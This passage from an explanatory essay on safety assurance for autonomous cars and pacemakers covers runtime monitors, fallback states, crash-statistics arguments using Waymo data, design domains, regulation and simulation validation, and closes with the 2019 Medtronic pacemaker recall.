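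Probabilistic shields require less certainty. They block an action only if the probability of staying safe afterwards is below a chosen threshold. Fulton and Platzer object to this kind of reasoning for cars because a disturbance with a 5% probability may still occur at some point in a long drive. One shield that Könighofer and colleagues discuss calculates the risks while the program runs, and only for the next few steps, which suits changing environments. But there is no limit on how long the calculation takes, so this shield is suitable only where the program can wait, which rules out a moving car.

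### Learning when to trust a component

Engineers sometimes don't know which conditions to monitor. A neural network that reads camera images may fail in low sun or rain, even though no one wrote down an assumption about either. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn such conditions from simulations. Its example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line.

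1. Engineers describe a range of conditions. In one scenario it rains in a third of the runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the line, facing up to 30 degrees away from it.
2. They simulate many runs and record where the aircraft strays, for example by more than 2.5 metres for more than ten time steps.
3. They cut the runs into short windows and label each one according to whether the aircraft strays soon afterwards.
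4. A learning algorithm produces a monitor that predicts this label from what the aircraft can observe in the window.

How far ahead the monitor has to predict depends on the fallback. If a pilot needs several seconds to take over, an alarm that sounds as the aircraft leaves the line comes too late. Torfah and colleagues also suggest basing the monitor on information such as the weather and the time of day rather than on the camera images or the network's output, which may be unreliable in the conditions the monitor has to detect.

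Some of the learning algorithms come with PAC guarantees, but these depend on the simulator reproducing the network's real failures. The monitor can also receive identical data in two windows that have different outcomes, for instance when a skid mark that it can't detect causes an error in interpreting the camera image. More data of the same kind would not fix this.

### Safe states for cars and for hearts

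A car can usually fall back on stopping, and a stationary car satisfies passive safety. But on a motorway another vehicle may hit it from behind. The Munich group therefore requires an escape manoeuvre to end in a suitable place. Reaching the shoulder takes longer than stopping in the lane, so the monitor has to raise the alarm earlier, and the proof has to cover the traffic the car crosses on the way.

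A pacemaker needs a default pacing mode instead. The mode-switch algorithm's fallback mode, which paces only the ventricle, is one candidate. It keeps the time between recorded events within the limit for any heart rhythm, so it needs a much weaker environment model than braking does. But it depends on the ventricular lead. If the monitor has found that this lead registers false signals, the default mode can also miss beats.

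The device could then ignore the lead and pace at a fixed rate. That prevents false signals from suppressing a pace. But if the heart is beating on its own, some pulses will come shortly after a natural beat, when they can set off a dangerous rhythm. The right default therefore depends on which assumption has failed, so the monitor has to identify that assumption as well as detect a failure.

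## What developers and regulators rely on when there is no proof

None of the proofs described so far covers a complete driverless taxi in city traffic, yet these taxis already carry paying passengers. Doctors also implant pacemakers that nobody has proved safe for every patient. Instead of proof, developers and regulators rely on crash statistics, restrictions on where a car may drive, simulations, tests and engineering standards.

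### Three divided by the mileage

Crash statistics need no environment model, because the cars meet real traffic. Suppose a fleet has the same small probability λ of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn).

If the rate λ of fatal crashes per mile were more than 3/n, the probability of driving n miles without one would be below e^(−3), or about 5%. After n miles without a fatal crash, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n, which is the rule for independent tests with each mile counted as a test.

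*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used this reasoning to show how little test driving can establish about deaths. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to the US road safety agency, NHTSA (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026). This lower rate raises the requirement to 294 million miles.

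If the fleet has one fatal crash, the upper bound on its death rate becomes 4.74/n, because e^(−4.74)·(1 + 4.74) is about 5%, and the required distance rises to 465 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires observing about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

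### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If none of them had involved a death, the rule would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the national figure. Waymo considers its mileage too small to test fatal crashes separately and counts them together with serious injuries. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death involving a Waymo car in Dallas in August, after the published data ends. According to police, another car had hit the man first.

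The national rate is also a poor comparison for a robotaxi fleet. It includes motorways and rural roads, and it divides total deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, this method gives one crash per 200 miles, even though each car crashed after 100 miles. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes for both its own fleet and human drivers, uses police records from the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

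On this basis, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even though three is a small number. With 95% confidence, the fleet's long-run average for this distance is below 7.8 crashes, and even 7.8 would be 87% fewer than 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, though the difference varied by city.

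| Location | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The injury crash figures for human drivers include a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo acknowledges that this is a national estimate and may not fit each city. The human figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

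The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The fleet had 88 of these rear-end crashes, almost half of its injury crashes. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

Engineers have evidence besides mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes a criticism that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. A more realistic method is to calculate how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose they are 80% confident, from a car's design and earlier tests, that its rate of fatal crashes is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and otherwise expect a rate of 2. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 95%. That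 is far less driving than 294 million miles, but the result depends on the initial 80%, which somebody has to justify and which a safety proof could help support.

### After an update or in a new city

All these calculations assume that λ stays constant. The same contributor points out that even the best case requires "invariance of everything", including the software and the roads. Waymo changes its software regularly and pools the miles from all releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes for a comparison.

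Quartz (2026) reported that the fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, so it covered roughly 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, a new release would need about a year and a half without a fatal crash to match the national rate. Injury crashes would reveal a problem sooner. The fleet has about 33 of them per 50 million miles, so a release that doubled that rate would probably be noticeable within a month or two, though only after people had been hurt.

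Some faults hardly affect crash rates. Passing a stopped school bus, for example, rarely causes a crash, but it is most dangerous when a child is crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they could pass a school bus that had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. It had updated the software by November, but Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update, and that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes another recall, in June 2026, after Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

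The results also do not transfer directly to a new city. San Francisco's human drivers have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Los Angeles, yet Waymo's rate is lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. The human crash rate in a new city is therefore a poor guide to how Waymo's cars will do there. None of the five locations gets much snow, so the data show almost nothing about driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz add that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

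Before a release, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of that evidence comes from simulation. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure depends on a model of how everyone else would have moved, so this evidence still relies on a model of the environment.

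### Limiting where the car may drive

Developers can also simplify the environment by designing an automated driving system to work only in certain conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather or times of day. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) gives the example of a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h, in Gothenburg and in daylight. The paper notes that no standard procedure exists for finding all the conditions that an ODD description needs.

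A proof can help to find the assumptions that a controller's safety depends on. Selvaraj and colleagues place a small safety controller behind an ordinary controller, which can be of any design. The safety controller receives a critical position and the highest speed permitted there, and it overrides any acceleration that would make it impossible to keep to that speed. They proved five versions safe with KeYmaera X, and for each proof they had to state the controller's assumptions about the car.

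A safety proof for a self-driving car may depend on how hard the car can brake. If the proof uses the figure for a dry road, the operational design domain (ODD), which defines the conditions the car is designed to drive in, must exclude wet roads. An ODD of "Gothenburg in daylight" does not exclude them.

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken brake sensor. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as the shiny surfaces that caused errors in the racing car's lidar readings. Selvaraj and colleagues write that the complexity of automated driving makes some objectives in such standards hard to meet, including providing evidence that the safety requirements are correct.

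Regulations can set limits on the environment too. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, specifies when the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in. Provided that the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement is visible in time, the automated car must prevent a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds,

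where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared removes this difference over a distance of v_rel²/(2·6), and dividing by v_rel gives the first term. The second allows for a delay. A car that is 10 metres per second faster must therefore cope with any such vehicle that enters its lane more than 11.8 metres ahead. If a driver cuts in more closely, the rule doesn't require the car to avoid her. This is an assumed limit of the same kind as those in RSS, but with the number fixed by law.

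Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can use simulation as evidence for approval if they show that their simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing the results with physical tests. These comparisons are easiest for common manoeuvres, but a learned traffic simulator may be wrong mainly about rare ones. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes through investigations and recalls, as it did with the robotaxis.

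### Judging a model of a patient

Medical device manufacturers also submit simulations to regulators. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a standard for judging them, V&V 40, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published its own guidance. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) summarises both as requiring more evidence for a model the more a decision relies on it and the more serious a wrong decision would be. A heart model that helps engineers choose which pacemaker settings to test on the bench needs fairly little evidence, while one that replaces a test on patients needs much more.

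V&V stands for verification and validation. In this field, verification means checking that the computer solved the model's equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations describe the patient. Dovelos illustrates the difference with pulsed field ablation, which destroys diseased heart tissue with electric pulses. Models predict how deep the damage goes. An untrusted program solves the equations and returns extra data with its answer. To verify the solution, a small independent program uses that data to compute guaranteed limits on the numerical error.

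For one electrode at 1,000 volts, this method proved that the modelled damage reaches a depth of between 3.50 and 3.75 millimetres. The result assumes that tissue dies at 700 volts per centimetre. An earlier study cited by Dovelos found that thresholds of 270 to 500 volts per centimetre fit the depth of real damage, while thresholds of 790 to 1,000 fit its width. Dovelos states that the proof covers only numerical error, so it does not reduce the much larger uncertainty about the threshold.

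The same method exposed a weakness in a standard check, in which engineers repeat a calculation on finer and finer grids to see whether the answer settles. Programs deliberately written to solve the wrong equations passed this check. Comparison with the independent program either refuted their results or provided no support for them.

The FDA issued separate guidance in 2023 on devices that measure a patient's response and adjust treatment automatically, such as machines that control anaesthetics or fluids. It recommends that manufacturers analyse what happens when a sensor is unreliable, give the device a safe fallback mode, and justify any patient model they use for testing, but it does not require a formal proof.

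### The case for proof, from people who sell it

Formal proof is generally optional in developing medical software. Manufacturers follow IEC 62304, an international standard for the software's life cycle, and usually meet its requirements by testing. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device) that makers of artificial organs should add proofs at every stage. The chief executive and chief technology officer of Runtime Verification co-wrote the paper, and they have a commercial interest in its conclusion because their company sells formal verification.

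Regulators and operators can accept proofs as evidence of safety. Canada's nuclear regulator accepted them for the shutdown software at the Darlington power station. The software for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro has run since 1998, and its developers report finding no faults in that time. But the trains run on their own tracks, so their surroundings are far easier to describe than a patient's body.

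Malhotra and colleagues promise too much in places, such as a device "that will never compromise a patient's life". In their discussion, they acknowledge that a proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, relies on unverified assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and requires an argument that the model matches the software. For the complete system, they propose verifying the device together with a model of the patient. They present the result as conditional on stated assumptions, but they do not explain how a manufacturer would establish that the patient model is right.

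### A sequence of events that stopped the pacing

A 2019 recall shows that a pacemaker can fail even when its timing rules are sound. Medtronic's *Dual Chamber IPG Circuit Error* (2019) describes a fault in 156,957 pacemakers sold worldwide from March 2017. If a particular combination of events occurred while the device was processing a beat sensed in the atrium, it stopped pacing both chambers until it sensed a beat in the ventricle. A patient whose ventricles never beat on their own could therefore be left without a pulse. During the pause, the device did not respond to a doctor's programmer or to a magnet.

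The FDA placed the recall in Class I, its most serious category. Medtronic traced the fault to a design change in an integrated circuit, and the FDA's record for one of the models, *Class 1 Device Recall ATTESTA L DR MRI SureScan* (2019), gives the cause as "Component design/selection". Healthcare Purchasing News' *Medtronic, Inc. recalls Dual Chamber Implantable Pulse Generators (IPGs)* (2019) instead called the fault a software error.

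Medtronic knew of four noticeable pauses, in two patients, and of no deaths. Yet it estimated that a device in an affected mode had a 2.8% chance each month of pausing for at least 1.5 seconds. If half of the devices had been operating in such a mode, about 2,200 would have paused every month. Most patients presumably noticed nothing because their own heartbeat soon ended the pause. Field reports can therefore miss nearly all occurrences of a fault, including those that would warn of a death.

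The danger would also have been hard to find in a clinical trial. Medtronic estimated that each patient had a 0.021% risk of dying from the fault before a remedy became available, slightly less than the 0.027% risk of dying from replacing the device. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of 0.021% takes about 14,300 patients with no deaths from this cause.

The random heart model includes the dangerous case because it allows the ventricles to stay inactive for any length of time. A model checker given an accurate model of the new circuit could have found the pause. However, Jiang and colleagues' proof starts from the specification, which does not contain this fault, so the proof would have remained correct even as the device failed.

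Until it had a fix, Medtronic advised doctors to switch most patients at risk to a mode that does not sense the atrium, because the fault could not occur in that mode. In September 2019 it released a software update that resets the pacing cycle whenever the fault occurs, so the patient may miss a single beat.
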